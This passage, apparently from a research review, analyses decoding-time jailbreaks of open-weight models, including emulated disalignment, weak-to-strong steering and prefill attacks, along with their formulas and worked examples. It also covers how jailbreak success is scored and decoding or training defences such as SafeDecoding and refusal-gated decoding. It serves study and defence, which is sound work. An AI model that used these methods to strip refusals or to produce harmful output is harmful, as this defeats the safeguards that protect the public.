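A model that complies once in 200 tries gives the attacker more to work with than one that complies once in four.

The exact equations give the same result in general form. If a developer trains with a reward $r$ of strength $s$, the aligned model's probabilities are proportional to $\pi_{\text{base}}\,e^{s r}$, and the reversed model's are proportional to $\pi_{\text{base}}\,e^{-\alpha s r}$. Doubling $s$ at a fixed $\alpha$ therefore doubles the exponent that pushes the reversed model towards harm.

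But only the product $\alpha s$ matters, and the attacker chooses $\alpha$, so a weakly aligned model with a large $\alpha$ gives the same result as a strongly aligned one with a small $\alpha$. In the table, the 0.50 model reaches about 88% compliance if $\alpha$ rises from 1 to 6. So in the ideal theory, stronger alignment doesn't raise the maximum compliance an attacker can reach. It helps the attacker in practice because a large $\alpha$ breaks the text. A strongly aligned model records the direction of safety more clearly, so the decoder can reverse it with a smaller $\alpha$ and less distortion.

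Zhou and colleagues tested the claim with models they had trained themselves. They fine-tuned a starting model on both the better and the worse answers from the Anthropic dataset, then aligned it for safety at seven increasing strengths and applied emulated disalignment to each version. For comparison, they trained seven harmful versions directly by reversing the preferences, which required a machine with eight GPUs. A reward model trained on the same dataset scored the answers to harmful requests.

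Over most of the range, safer models became more harmful after reversal. With $\alpha = 1$, emulated disalignment also produced more harmful answers than direct training of the same strength. This is surprising because the two should tie in the exact theory, and the token-by-token shortcut should do worse. One possible explanation is that the direct training fell short of its optimum, which would make it a weak baseline.

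The pattern reversed at the highest strengths, where emulated disalignment did far worse than direct training, tended to produce very short answers, and needed a smaller $\alpha$ to work at all. Zhou and colleagues suspect that decoding one token at a time can't make the adjustments across a whole answer that serious harm requires. So the backfiring effect peaks, and the safest models in the experiment were past that peak unless the attacker lowered $\alpha$.

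The experiment is cleaner than the tests on released models, but the same preference data defined "safe" in training and "harmful" in scoring. A low score means that an answer resembles the ones people rejected, which include rude and unhelpful answers as well as dangerous ones.

A test with released models weakly supports the same conclusion. Three of the families share a vocabulary, so Zhou and colleagues could pair the base model from one with the aligned model from another. Llama 2's chat model, which was the hardest of the three to corrupt with a malicious prompt, was the most effective contrast for both the Llama 1 and the Llama 2 base models. In each case it beat Vicuna, the aligned model from the Llama 1 family, by only about one point, and the aligned model from the Alpaca family, which was the easiest to corrupt, by about 9 to 10 points. With the Alpaca family's own base model,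 however, the Alpaca aligned model was slightly more effective than Llama 2's, so a match between the two models matters too.

There seems to be no published replication or rebuttal on a 2025 or 2026 pair of models, and the support since then is indirect. West and Aydin (2024), in *The AI Alignment Paradox*, had argued separately that training a model to tell good from bad isolates the distinction an adversary wants to invert. In one of their examples, which applies even to a closed model, an attacker asks the model to rewrite biased statements as fair ones. The model complies, and the attacker uses the pairs to train another model to do the reverse. Like the log ratio, this method uses a model's good behaviour to produce bad behaviour. The article is an opinion piece that sketches such attacks without measuring them.

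*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) tested a different kind of attack, fine-tuning 12 open models on insecure code, which can make a model behave badly on unrelated questions. Models that were better aligned at the start degraded more, with a correlation of −0.60 that persisted after controlling for model size. Schreiber and Goldstein caution that this may reflect a general sensitivity to fine-tuning. The correlation may also arise partly because models with higher starting scores have further to fall. Only two of the 12 models became broadly misaligned in both training runs, so a well-aligned model often kept its good behaviour.

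### Releasing both versions

Zhou and colleagues warn that attackers could exploit the release of a strong base model alongside its safety-aligned version, and they ask the community to reconsider open access to language models, even safety-aligned ones. Their evidence supports a narrower conclusion, because an attacker could already get harmful text by prompting the base model alone, and adding the aligned version raised the rate of flagged outputs by 6 to 10 points. If either model deserves more scrutiny, it is the base model.

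Many companies now share only their fine-tuned models, according to Raschka's *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (2026). Without the base model, no one can run the formula as published, but this is a weak obstacle. VentureBeat (2025) reported that within two weeks of OpenAI's release of its GPT-OSS models, Jack Morris, a PhD student at Cornell Tech, had retrained the smaller one to behave much like a base model. The retrained model gave instructions that the original would refuse to give, so someone who has it has little need to compare it with another model. Morris claimed to have recovered the base model's probabilities "with some error", not its weights, and the model still sometimes behaved like a polite assistant when the prompt looked like a chat. An attacker can also do without a base model. *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?* (2026) reports removing much of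 a 320-billion-parameter model's refusal behavior by editing the released weights without further training.

Withholding the base model also makes it harder for outsiders to check a model for faults, because they need both versions to do the same subtraction. The general technique, logit diff amplification, exaggerates whatever fine-tuning changed, so rare bad behaviour turns up in fewer samples. Anthropic devoted a section of its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to it, and *Diff Mining* (2026) uses logit differences between versions of a model to work out what a developer trained it to do. *Inference-Time Toxicity Mitigation in Protein Language Models* (2026) uses an equation identical in form to the attack's, but subtracts the logits of a copy fine-tuned on toxic proteins, so the decoder steers away from toxicity. Zhou and colleagues themselves suggest using the attack to generate examples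 for safety training.

A developer who releases both a base model and its aligned version therefore needs to test them together, because the aligned model's refusal rate alone doesn't measure what the two can produce in combination. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that open-weight models need their own margin of safety.

Another option is to make the base model safer. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) moves part of the safety training into pretraining, though it assumes a closed model that attackers can reach only through the developer's service. Under the formula, safer pretraining might help against emulated disalignment, but further alignment could undo much of the benefit. If safer pretraining changes the base model's probabilities in the worked example to 0.70 for refusing, 0.05 for complying and 0.25 for anything else, reversal with the same aligned model as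 before yields compliance about 9% of the time, down from 87%. But if the developer then aligns that model further, until it complies once in 2,000 tries, the ratio between the two models' probabilities of complying grows again and reversal yields compliance about 79% of the time.

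## How good are the answers these attacks produce?

An attack can get past a model's refusal and still produce a useless answer. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) re-ran a published jailbreak that translated harmful requests into Scots Gaelic and had a reported success rate of 43% against GPT-4. The outputs were generally vacuous or incoherent. Counting non-refusals measures only whether a model complies, but a useful answer also depends on whether the model is capable of giving one.

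### Phrase lists, classifiers and rubrics

The cheapest way to score an answer is to check it for stock refusal phrases, as Zhao and colleagues did. A harm classifier is a judge model trained specifically to decide whether an answer carries out the harmful request. A graded rubric has a judge model rate several qualities of the answer separately and then combines the ratings. The StrongREJECT rubric uses

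$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}$$

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. The judge rates how specific and how convincing the answer is from 1 to 5, and the program rescales both ratings to run from 0 to 1. An answer with a 3 for specificity and a 5 for being convincing scores (0.5 + 1)/2, or 0.75. Rambling text with no content scores 0, the same as a refusal.

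Souly and colleagues paid five people to rate 1,361 answers that four models gave to a mixture of jailbreak prompts, and compared automatic scoring methods with the median human rating. All scores run from 0 to 1.

| Method | Average error | Average overestimate | Agreement with people on which jailbreaks work best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | 0.580 | 0.484 | −0.39 |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 0.197 | −0.161 | −0.10 |
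| HarmBench classifier | 0.090 | 0.013 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT rubric | 0.077 | 0.012 | 0.85 |

The last column is a rank correlation for GPT-3.5 Turbo only, where 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse order. Phrase matching overrated the jailbreaks and tended to rank them in reverse order, partly because the prompts that got the most compliance often made the answers worse. When Souly and colleagues applied 37 jailbreaks to an uncensored model, which would have answered anyway, the jailbreaks that best overcame refusals in other models tended to produce its worst answers.

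The classifier and the rubric had small errors partly because many answers were easy to score. Judging by the figures, people gave about three-quarters of the answers a 0. On the rest, the average error was 0.20 for the rubric, 0.24 for the classifier and 0.76 for the moderation tool, so the moderation tool missed most of the harm that people saw.

A more recent comparison gives similar results for the better methods. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, ran six evaluators on two sets of answers that people had already labelled, with the same judge model behind the five that needed one. On the first set, the StrongREJECT rubric agreed with the labels 89.5% of the time and the HarmBench classifier 88.3%. A newer method called JADES, which splits each request into weighted sub-questions and scores the answer to each, did best at 92.3%. (The team that built JADES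 also built that set, but JADES did best on the other set as well.)

The second set contains 330 answers with no outright refusals, 73 of which people had labelled as successful jailbreaks. A judge prompt from the JailbreakBench benchmark agreed with people 85.5% of the time, but calling every answer a failure would have scored 78%. The judge's published precision and recall figures imply that it counted 85 answers as successes, 30 of them wrongly, and missed 18 real successes. Its success rate of 26% is close to the human figure of 22% only because the wrongly counted successes partly offset the missed ones.

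Neither the classifier nor the rubric checks whether an answer is true. "Specific" and "convincing" describe how an answer reads, so a detailed, confident answer can score 1 even if it is wrong.

### The harm scores for weak-to-strong jailbreaking

Besides the success rate, Zhao and colleagues reported two measures of how harmful the answers were. The harm score is a reward model's score with the sign reversed, so a higher score means an answer that people would like less. The GPT-4 score runs from 1, for a refusal, to 5, for an answer that fully carries out the forbidden request. The AdvBench results for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 are below, with the small unsafe model's own results in the last row.

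| Method | Success rate | Harm score | GPT-4 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.2% | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| Best top-k setting | 61.9% | 1.16 | 1.13 |
| Weak-to-strong, base model as helper | 35.7% | 3.11 | 3.36 |
| Weak-to-strong, fine-tuned helper | 99.2% | 3.90 | 4.07 |
| Small unsafe model alone | 96.5% | 3.36 | 3.47 |

The top-k search has a higher success rate than steering with a base model, but steering scores much higher on both harm measures. Even if the GPT-4 average for top-k includes refusals, which score 1, the responses counted as successes averaged only about 1.2.

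It isn't clear which answers the averages cover. With the base model as helper, the attack succeeded on 35.7% of requests and had an average GPT-4 score of 3.36. If the other 64.3% were refusals with a score of 1, the successes would have to average about 7.6, but the maximum score is 5. So either this average leaves out refusals, or the phrase list counted some harmful answers as refusals.

The harm scores also match human ratings only loosely. The two crowd workers who confirmed the phrase list's classifications also rated how harmful each answer was, and Zhao and colleagues kept the higher rating. The correlation with these ratings was 0.43 for the reward model and 0.47 for GPT-4, which they call strong but most researchers would call moderate. The correlations may be low partly because nearly all the answers were harmful, which left less variation to predict. The reward model's harm score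 is also a preference score with the sign reversed, and people dislike answers for many reasons, so a clumsy or mistaken answer can get a high harm score.

One example in the paper shows that an answer can get the top mark with about as much detail as a dictionary entry. The request was for a detailed description of how to commit tax fraud. The small unsafe model's answer scored 4, and the attacked 70-billion-parameter model's answer scored 5. The higher-scoring answer explained that people file false returns or fail to file, and that the authorities take this seriously and fine those they catch.

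### Is the large model only repeating the small one?

Zhao and colleagues argue from low BLEU scores that the large model does more than copy its small helper. On AdvBench, the BLEU score between the 70-billion-parameter target's answers and the helper's was 0.16. The answers shared about 21% of their two-word sequences by a related measure, ROUGE-2, so the wording clearly differs.

By contrast, a third measure, sentence similarity, gives some evidence against a large contribution from the bigger model. It compares meaning by turning each text into a list of numbers, and a score of 1 means the same meaning. The answers scored 0.79 on AdvBench and 0.86 on MaliciousInstruct. They used different words to say similar things. This evidence is weak because two answers to the same question will always be similar in topic, and one may still contain details that the other lacks.

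The attacked models' higher harm scores don't settle whether their answers are better informed than the small helper model's. On AdvBench, the attacked 13-billion-parameter model scored 3.85 and the attacked 70-billion-parameter model 3.90, and on MaliciousInstruct they scored 4.29 and 4.30. If the scores reflected the attacked model's knowledge, the larger model, with five times as many parameters, should have outscored the smaller one by more. The main results also used a steering strength $\alpha$ of 1.5, and harm scores rose with $\alpha$. Some of the gain over the helper may therefore come from exaggerating the difference between the two small models, which makes the text more harmful in tone but not better informed.

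### The jailbreak tax

Questions with known answers avoid most of these problems. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, point out that grading an answer about weapons takes expertise, and that outsiders usually have no unrestricted version of the model to compare the answers with. They therefore made models refuse harmless questions in mathematics and biology, where anyone can check the answers, and used the same models before this change as the baseline.

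They define the jailbreak tax as

$$\text{JTax} = \frac{\text{BaseUtil} - \text{JailUtil}}{\text{BaseUtil}}$$

where BaseUtil is the share of questions that the unrestricted model gets right, and JailUtil is the share that the attacked model gets right among the questions it answers. Suppose an unrestricted model gets 80 out of 100 questions right. After training to refuse, and under attack, it answers 60 and gets 45 of them right. JailUtil is 45/60, or 75%, and the tax is (80 − 75)/80, or about 6%. The attacker ends up with 45 correct answers instead of 80, but the tax leaves out the 40 refusals because the success rate already counts them.

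Nikolić and colleagues got models to refuse in three ways. They told models in the system prompt to refuse a subject, or fine-tuned them on pairs of questions and refusals. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they relied on the model's safety training and reworded school mathematics problems to be about things like bombs and drug deals, without changing the numbers. The strange wording alone could make the problems harder, so they made a second version about unicorns and magic potions and used the model's accuracy on that as the baseline.

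The loss of accuracy varied greatly between attacks. PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the prompt until the target complies, cut accuracy on school mathematics by about 90% when the target was the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Fine-tuning away the refusals or filling the prompt with many examples of compliant answers barely reduced accuracy. This rules out refusal training as the cause of the loss, since the model could still solve the problems. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, PAIR and a related attack got answers to over 99% of the reworded problems, but accuracy fell by up to 26%. An attack's success rate was a poor predictor of the loss, and neither larger models nor easier questions reliably reduced it.

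None of the eight attacks in the study manipulates the decoder. Those that reduce answer quality most rewrite the text around the question, and putting a mathematics problem inside an elaborate story may well make it harder for the model to follow. Decoding attacks leave the question unchanged, so they probably reduce quality less, unless the altered token scores or the forced opening of the response disrupt the reasoning that follows.

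### Mathematics under steering

Lu and colleagues tested the quality of answers produced by weak-to-strong steering. Their target was a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 that Nikolić's team had trained to refuse mathematics. The helper was the ordinary 8-billion-parameter version, and the small safe model was a copy of the helper with the same refusal training as the target. The table gives the share of 300 problems answered correctly at three levels of MATH, a set of competition problems, with refusals counted as wrong.

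| Model | Level 1 | Level 3 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target steered with the new variant | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.19 |
| Target steered with the earlier rule, first 40 tokens only | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.13 |
| Unrestricted 70-billion-parameter model | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| Helper alone | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.10 |

Level 3 is the most informative. The steered model got 55% of the problems right, compared with 52% for the unrestricted model and 37% for the helper. Its lead over the unrestricted model is nine problems, which could be due to chance, but its lead over the helper is 54 problems, which is too large to be. This is much better evidence than BLEU scores that a large model's abilities survive the attack. The school mathematics results are less useful here because the helper already got 85% right.

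Lu and colleagues report negative jailbreak taxes for these results, −0.15 at level 3 and −0.08 at level 5, which would mean that the attack improved the model. They attribute this to a selection effect. Hard problems need longer reasoning and are more likely to end in a refusal, so the problems the attacked model answers are easier than average.

Suppose the unrestricted model's 80 correct answers in the earlier example came from 54 of 60 easy questions and 26 of 40 hard ones. An attack that gets answers only to the easy questions, without making those answers worse, has a JailUtil of 54/60, or 90%, and a tax of −12.5%. This happened at Level 5, where the steered model solved fewer problems than the unrestricted one (0.19 against 0.22) but had a negative tax because it answered only 80% of the problems.

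Selection can't explain the level 1 result, where the steered model solved 79% of all the problems and the unrestricted one 70%. The baseline looks too low. Nikolić and colleagues measured the same unrestricted model at 90.1% on level 1 and 77.1% on level 3, compared with 70% and 52% in Lu and colleagues' test. Lu and colleagues cut answers off after 1,000 tokens, which would hurt any model that writes long solutions, and ran the models at reduced numerical precision. If steering made the solutions shorter, the steered model would lose fewer of them to the cut-off. The safest conclusion is that steering did little harm to accuracy compared with a baseline run under the same token limit and precision.

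The test also favoured the attacker. The small safe model had been through the same refusal training as the target, a closer match than an attacker could count on, and the helper was a capable model that had not been fine-tuned on harmful text. The experiment left the target's knowledge of mathematics intact, whereas a developer may have kept some dangerous material out of a model's training data.

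### What a prefill costs

Struppek and colleagues measured how much prefills reduce accuracy by adding them to ordinary questions that the models would have answered anyway. This avoids a selection effect because there are no refusals to exclude. The questions came from MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

GPT-OSS-120B became much less accurate when prefills made it skip its reasoning stage, which was also how general prefills got it to comply with nearly every harmful request. It scored 96.2% on MATH-500 without a prefill, and almost every kind of prefill lowered that score by 10 to 54 percentage points. The three kinds that worked best across models on harmful requests lowered it by 17.4, 37.7 and 33.9 points, or about 18%, 39% and 35% of its original accuracy. On GPQA Diamond, the average loss was 14.8 points.

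Most of that loss seems to come from skipping the reasoning. The prefill tailored to this model let it keep reasoning and still worked on most harmful requests, and it lowered the model's scores by only 4.8 points on MATH-500 and 4.1 on GPQA Diamond. The two Qwen3-Next models, which kept reasoning under attack, lost little or nothing on MATH-500 with most prefills. The exceptions were mainly prefills that scrambled or broke up the text, and those rarely worked as attacks. So an attacker who wants a capable answer from GPT-OSS does better with a tailored prefill than with a general one.

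### Whether the harmful answers are correct

All the accuracy figures above come from harmless questions. Struppek and colleagues did not check whether the harmful answers were factually correct, because that would take sensitive expertise. They expect most of these answers to be largely correct, since the same models are usually accurate on ordinary questions, and they argue that many harmful requests need factual knowledge more than reasoning. The Qwen3-Next results fit that expectation better than the GPT-OSS results do, because GPT-OSS also lost accuracy on GPQA Diamond, which depends heavily on knowledge.

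The other two studies have the same gap. Zhao and colleagues used crowd workers, who could judge whether an answer looked harmful but probably not whether a technical procedure would work. Lu and colleagues used automatic judges for harmful requests and checked correctness only for the mathematics. None of the three studies had relevant specialists check the harmful answers, so their success rates and harm scores are best read as upper limits on how often an attacker got working help.

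Nikolić and colleagues also tested the attacks on 1,000 multiple-choice biosecurity questions from the WMDP benchmark, which are somewhat closer to harmful requests than mathematics problems are. The unrestricted 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 scored 79.2%, and the attacks that barely reduced accuracy in mathematics barely reduced it here too. But picking the right answer out of four is much easier than writing a correct procedure, which can fail because of a single wrong step. Nikolić and colleagues suggest that developers give researchers access to unaligned versions of their models, and that researchers test these on harmful tasks with checkable results, such as cybersecurity tasks where they can check whether a program works.

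## Do safety-aware decoders help when the attacker runs the decoder?

Anyone who downloads a model's weights chooses which decoder to run, so an attacker can avoid using a safety-aware one. A defender who controls the decoder can change scores and force tokens just as an attacker can. Several research groups have built decoders that push an answer towards a refusal when a request seems harmful, and these decoders do well against hostile prompts.

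### SafeDecoding

In *SafeDecoding*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) first examined Vicuna's token scores under attack. An adversarial suffix had made "Sure" by far the most likely first token, but "I", "Sorry" and "As", which often open refusals, were still among the top candidates. LINT had exploited the reverse case, in which a refusal ranks first but a compliant opening remains among the lower-ranked candidates.

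SafeDecoding needs a second model, the expert, which is a copy of the original with stronger refusals. To make it, the researchers collected 36 harmful questions from 18 categories, had the original model answer each one twice, and used GPT-4 to keep only clear refusals. Fine-tuning the copy on these refusals took under a minute. They avoided public refusal datasets because unfamiliar wording could change the expert's most likely tokens so much that the two models would share few of them.

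At each protected step, the decoder combines the two models as follows:

1. It takes the $k$ most likely tokens from each model, using the smallest $k$ for which the two lists share at least five tokens. Only the shared tokens remain as candidates.
2. It gives each candidate $x$ the score
$$P(x) = p(x) + \alpha\,\big(p'(x) - p(x)\big)$$
where $p$ is the original model's probability, $p'$ is the expert's, and $\alpha$ is 3 in the main tests.
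3. It rescales the scores and picks a token in the usual way.

Suppose a jailbreak prompt has made the original model likely to comply, and consider three of the candidates.

| First token | Original model | Expert | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure" | 0.90 | 0.10 | −1.50 |
| "I" | 0.05 | 0.80 | 2.30 |
| "As" | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

The tests used greedy decoding, which needs only the ranking of the scores, so the answer starts with "I" even though a negative score can't be a probability. On a harmless request, the two models should mostly agree, so the ranking should barely change.

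The decoder does this for only the first two tokens, then decodes normally. Steering every token could make the model too cautious with ordinary users and would require running two models throughout. The researchers also expected two tokens to be enough, because earlier work had shown that an agreeable opening usually leads to a harmful answer.

The table shows success rates for four prompt attacks on two models from 2023. The attacks are GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN (which evolves whole prompts with a genetic algorithm), and DeepInception (which uses a ready-made template).

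| Attack | Vicuna, no defence | Vicuna, SafeDecoding | Llama 2, no defence | Llama 2, SafeDecoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 100% | 4% | 32% | 0% |
| AutoDAN | 88% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| PAIR | 88% | 4% | 18% | 4% |
| DeepInception | 100% | 0% | 10% | 0% |

The researchers compared SafeDecoding with six other defences, including a filter for odd-looking prompts, paraphrasing, and a reminder to behave responsibly. None of the six reduced DeepInception's success rate on Vicuna below 88%. SafeDecoding did worse on Dolphin, a model whose makers had removed its refusals: DeepInception still succeeded every time, and PAIR's rate fell only from 82% to 64%.

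These success rates somewhat overstate how well the defence works, because they count an answer as safe if it contains a stock refusal phrase, and SafeDecoding works by producing such phrases at the start. Xu and colleagues report that the model first refused and then complied in 31 of 250 responses, which they call rare but is about one in eight. On Guanaco, another 2023 model, SafeDecoding cut DeepInception's success rate from 100% to 2%, but the average harm rating that GPT-4 gave the responses fell only from 4.34 to 2.54, on a scale where 1 is harmless. On Vicuna and Llama 2, the harm ratings under SafeDecoding were close to 1, so those results look sound.

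The drawbacks at first looked small. Scores on MT-Bench, a test of general helpfulness, fell by 1% for Vicuna and 5% for Llama 2, and generation took 7% and 3% longer. Using the expert alone would have cut Vicuna's score far more, from 6.70 to 3.46.

Harmless questions that merely sound dangerous were a harder test. On Llama 3.1 (8B) at temperature 2, *Refusal-Gated Decoding* reports that the model answered 88.1% of the harmless prompts in the JailbreakBench set with plain sampling and only 33.9% with SafeDecoding. (The expert had been built for Llama 3, so the mismatch may have made this worse.)

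### The attacks' arithmetic with the sign reversed

SafeDecoding's formula has the same structure as those behind weak-to-strong jailbreaking and emulated disalignment. Each takes one model's scores and adds a multiple of the difference between two models' scores. Weak-to-strong jailbreaking adds "unsafe minus safe" and emulated disalignment adds "base minus aligned", while SafeDecoding adds "expert minus original", so the safer model has the plus sign. SafeDecoding's formula can be rearranged as $(1-\alpha)\,p + \alpha\,p'$, where $p$ comes from the original model and $p'$ from the expert. With $\alpha = 3$, it goes past the expert, away from the original model, just as emulated disalignment goes past the base model.

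SafeDecoding is steadier than the attacks, however, because it subtracts probabilities, while they subtract the logarithms of probabilities. In the earlier example of a nonsense token, dividing one tiny probability by another multiplied the token's score by 1,000. Subtracting those two probabilities would change the score by about three millionths.

Restricting the candidates to shared tokens also keeps out nonsense, but if the original model ranks every refusal token very low, the shared list may fill up before it includes one. The expert's higher ranking of refusal tokens then has no effect.

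### A small safe model guiding a large one

Steering two tokens helps against attacks that work through the prompt, but with a prefill, the harmful answer is already under way when the decoder starts. Wang, Zhu and Cheng (2025) designed a decoder for this case in *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding*. Their expert is TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model that they fine-tuned with Qi and colleagues' recipe to recover from harmful openings. Like the small models in a weak-to-strong attack, the expert must share the large model's vocabulary.

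Replacing the expert with TinyLlama did not work on its own, because a strong weight on such a small model made answers to mathematics problems worse and a weak one did not stop the attacks. The researchers needed a way to tell when to rely on it.

One safety-aware decoder uses speculative decoding, with TinyLlama as the draft model, to judge whether a request is harmful. It tracks the match ratio, which is the share of recent tokens that the small model drafted and the combined model accepted. If the decoder accepts six drafted tokens out of seven, the ratio is 0.86, and the request is probably harmless. If it accepts two, the ratio is 0.29, which suggests that the large model is complying where the small one would refuse.

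When the ratio is high, the decoder uses the shared tokens and gives TinyLlama a weight of 0.3. If none of the large model's top few tokens is on the shared list, it uses the large model's own candidates. When the ratio is low, the decoder considers the top tokens of either model, so it can choose a refusal even if the large model ranks it very low. It also raises TinyLlama's weight to 0.8. These weights are for Llama 2; Vicuna needed higher ones. When a 13-billion-parameter model's answer looks suspicious, the output therefore comes mostly from TinyLlama, which is less than a tenth its size, though this matters little if the output is a refusal.

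The table shows success rates when each answer began with ten tokens of harmful text. The last column is for the large model after direct fine-tuning with the same recipe.

| Model | No defence | SafeDecoding | Speculative safety-aware decoding | Direct fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7B) | 33.0% | 33.9% | 3.6% | 1.2% |
| Llama 2 (13B) | 25.2% | 25.2% | 3.3% | not tested |
| Vicuna (7B) | 68.2% | 64.6% | 10.9% | 20.6% |

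SafeDecoding made almost no difference, probably because its expert model had learned to start with a refusal but had not learned to stop partway through an answer. With 40 tokens of harmful text, the newer decoder's rates rose to between 8% and 15%, still far below those of the undefended models.

The defence also cut Llama 2 (13B)'s time per token by 29%. False refusals on XSTest, a set of safe questions that sound unsafe, rose only from 20.0% to 20.8% on Llama 2 (7B), against 28.4% with SafeDecoding. The main loss was in mathematics, where the 13B model's score fell from 32.3% to 26.5%. Wang and colleagues didn't test a larger model, so it isn't clear how much a tiny expert would hold back a much more capable one.

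### Protecting refusals without reweighting

Two other designs leave the scores unchanged. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* is designed to preserve refusals that a model loses at high temperatures. Before sampling, the decoder generates a few tokens greedily and compares them with a list of that model's usual refusal openings. If the text stops matching, the decoder discards it and samples from the original prompt at the chosen temperature. If the text keeps matching, the user gets the greedy refusal.

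The evaluation covered seven models released since 2024, with 2,650 prompts. At temperature 2, plain sampling kept an average of 91.9% of the refusals that each model gave under greedy decoding, and the gated decoder kept 98.3%. The difference is larger for an attacker who samples repeatedly. With ten plain samples per prompt, between 14.5% and 38.2% of the refused prompts, depending on the model, got at least one coherent answer that wasn't a refusal. With the gate, the range was 1.5% to 11.9%.

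The check added 2.2% to 4.3% to the typical response time for prompts that the model would answer, and almost all of those prompts still got ordinary high-temperature sampling. Shieldstral, a separate classifier that screens prompts, preserved a similar share of refusals, but it sent 40% to 53% of the JailbreakBench prompts that the models would have answered to greedy decoding, which makes the output less varied.

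The gate preserves the model's temperature-zero behavior, including its mistakes. It doesn't help if a jailbreak prompt already gets a harmful greedy answer, and it makes wrong refusals of harmless questions more consistent.

Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability*, collect 72 of a model's refusals, note the first token of each, and make every answer start with one of those tokens, nearly always "I". This is a prefill used for defence, and most harmless answers can continue from it. On Vicuna it cut GCG's success rate from 98% to 0%, but another prompt attack, ReNeLLM, still succeeded 46% of the time, down from 100%. The forced word can also break a required format, since a valid JSON file can't begin with "I". Even after the researchers stripped out the extra text, Qwen2.5's score on a programming test fell from 72.0% to 63.4%.

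### Three kinds of access

An attacker who runs the model locally doesn't have to defeat any of these defences, because most software uses ordinary decoding by default and users have to add a safety-aware decoder themselves. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) makes the general point that control mechanisms can't constrain a model's inputs and outputs when malicious users hold the weights. Zhang and colleagues, who studied the grammar attack, assumed that a developer can't control how local users configure the decoder, so they looked only at defences built into the weights. Safety-aware decoders are therefore futile against this attacker, and the success rates above don't apply.

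Publishing a safety expert could slightly help an attacker who runs the decoder, because the attacker could reverse the contrast between the expert and a less safe model to favor harmful outputs. The added help is small because making an expert takes little work.

The criticism does not hold for a hosted service that controls its decoder. Outsiders can only send prompts, as in the tests by Xu et al. and Gu et al. The delays measured here are a few per cent, and Wang et al.'s decoder is faster than the undefended model, so added delay is a weak reason to set aside run-time defences for hosted models, as Zhang et al. do.

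Services can also repair damage caused by their own decoding methods. The team that measured how relaxed speculative decoding weakens refusals built SecureSD to fix this by correcting the early positions of an answer. Zhang and colleagues then tested it against planted instructions meant to delay harmful behaviour until after those positions. They report that SecureSD remained effective because the early correction had already set the direction of the response.

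The tests don't establish how well these decoders suit current services. The refusal-gated tests switched off reasoning in models that had it, and the other three designs were tested mainly on models that answer immediately. A reasoning model's first tokens begin its chain of thought, so a decoder that protects the first two output tokens may be protecting the wrong ones.

Some newer defences monitor the whole answer instead. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing* (2026) describes a decoder that checks the text so far at a random 20% of steps and replaces the answer with a fixed refusal if the text looks harmful. *TrajGuard* (2026) describes a similar defence that tracks the model's internal states and doesn't need a separate safety model.

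The details of a defence matter most when a service lets outsiders do part of the decoding, by accepting prefills or showing token probabilities. SafeDecoding would do almost nothing against prefills, while Wang and colleagues' decoder would stop most of them, at least on the older models they tested. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that existing defences broke down as harmful prefills got longer, but that a probe of the model's internal state kept refusals near 100% with prefills of up to 2,500 tokens.

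An attacker who has both probabilities and prefills is harder to defend against. In the hosted version of JULI, the user chooses every token, so the service's choice no longer matters. Reweighting is useless if the service shows the original model's probabilities, because the user never sees its effect. If the service shows the reweighted probabilities, the user also has to overcome the correction, which may or may not be difficult. None of the four papers on these decoders reports a test of this attack. A defence that checks the accumulated text and halts the answer should hold up better, since it doesn't depend on who picked the words.

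### Ordinary users of open-weight models

Defenders of these methods can reply that most people who run an open-weight model aren't attackers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) acknowledges that many users "will not have the skill or incentive" to remove safeguards, though it still treats highly motivated malicious actors as a concern. A user who raises the temperature for livelier prose or turns on a faster decoding method may unintentionally weaken refusals, and a safety-aware decoder would prevent some of that.

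The reply is right, but the benefit looks modest for a person working alone. At temperature 1, plain sampling in the refusal-gated tests already kept 94.0% to 99.7% of greedy refusals, depending on the model and the prompts, so the gate could add only a few percentage points. At temperature 2, the more common accident may be nonsense output. With Llama 3.1's default truncation, an automatic detector flagged 99.97% of the output as degenerate, and the researchers had to change the truncation method to get readable text. Many of the refusals that the gate preserved were also refusals of harmless questions, and someone who never asks for anything dangerous gains little from more reliable refusals.

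Safety-aware decoders help more when other people use the model. A company that runs an open-weight model behind its own chatbot controls the decoder, and its customers may include attackers. It may also have chosen a high temperature or a fast decoding method without testing how that affects refusals. The results from the hosted setting apply in full here, because the company is providing a hosted service to its customers.

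Whoever runs the model still has to install the defence, because the weights don't include it. The refusal-gated decoder needs its own list of refusal openings for each model, and SafeDecoding needs a matching expert model. The refusal-gated decoding paper compares the two methods on only one of its seven models because no compatible official expert existed for the other six.

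## Can training make refusals survive a hostile decoder?

An attacker can discard a safety-aware decoder, so a developer who releases weights can rely only on the protections trained into them. If alignment is shallow because the training data lacks examples of stopping a harmful answer that has already begun, the obvious remedy is to add such examples.

### Recovery training

Qi and colleagues built training examples from three parts: a harmful request $x$, a harmful answer $h$ and a refusal $r$. They cut the harmful answer off after its first $k$ tokens, often in mid-sentence, and trained the model to continue with the refusal. Ordinary training data hardly contains such texts. The objective is

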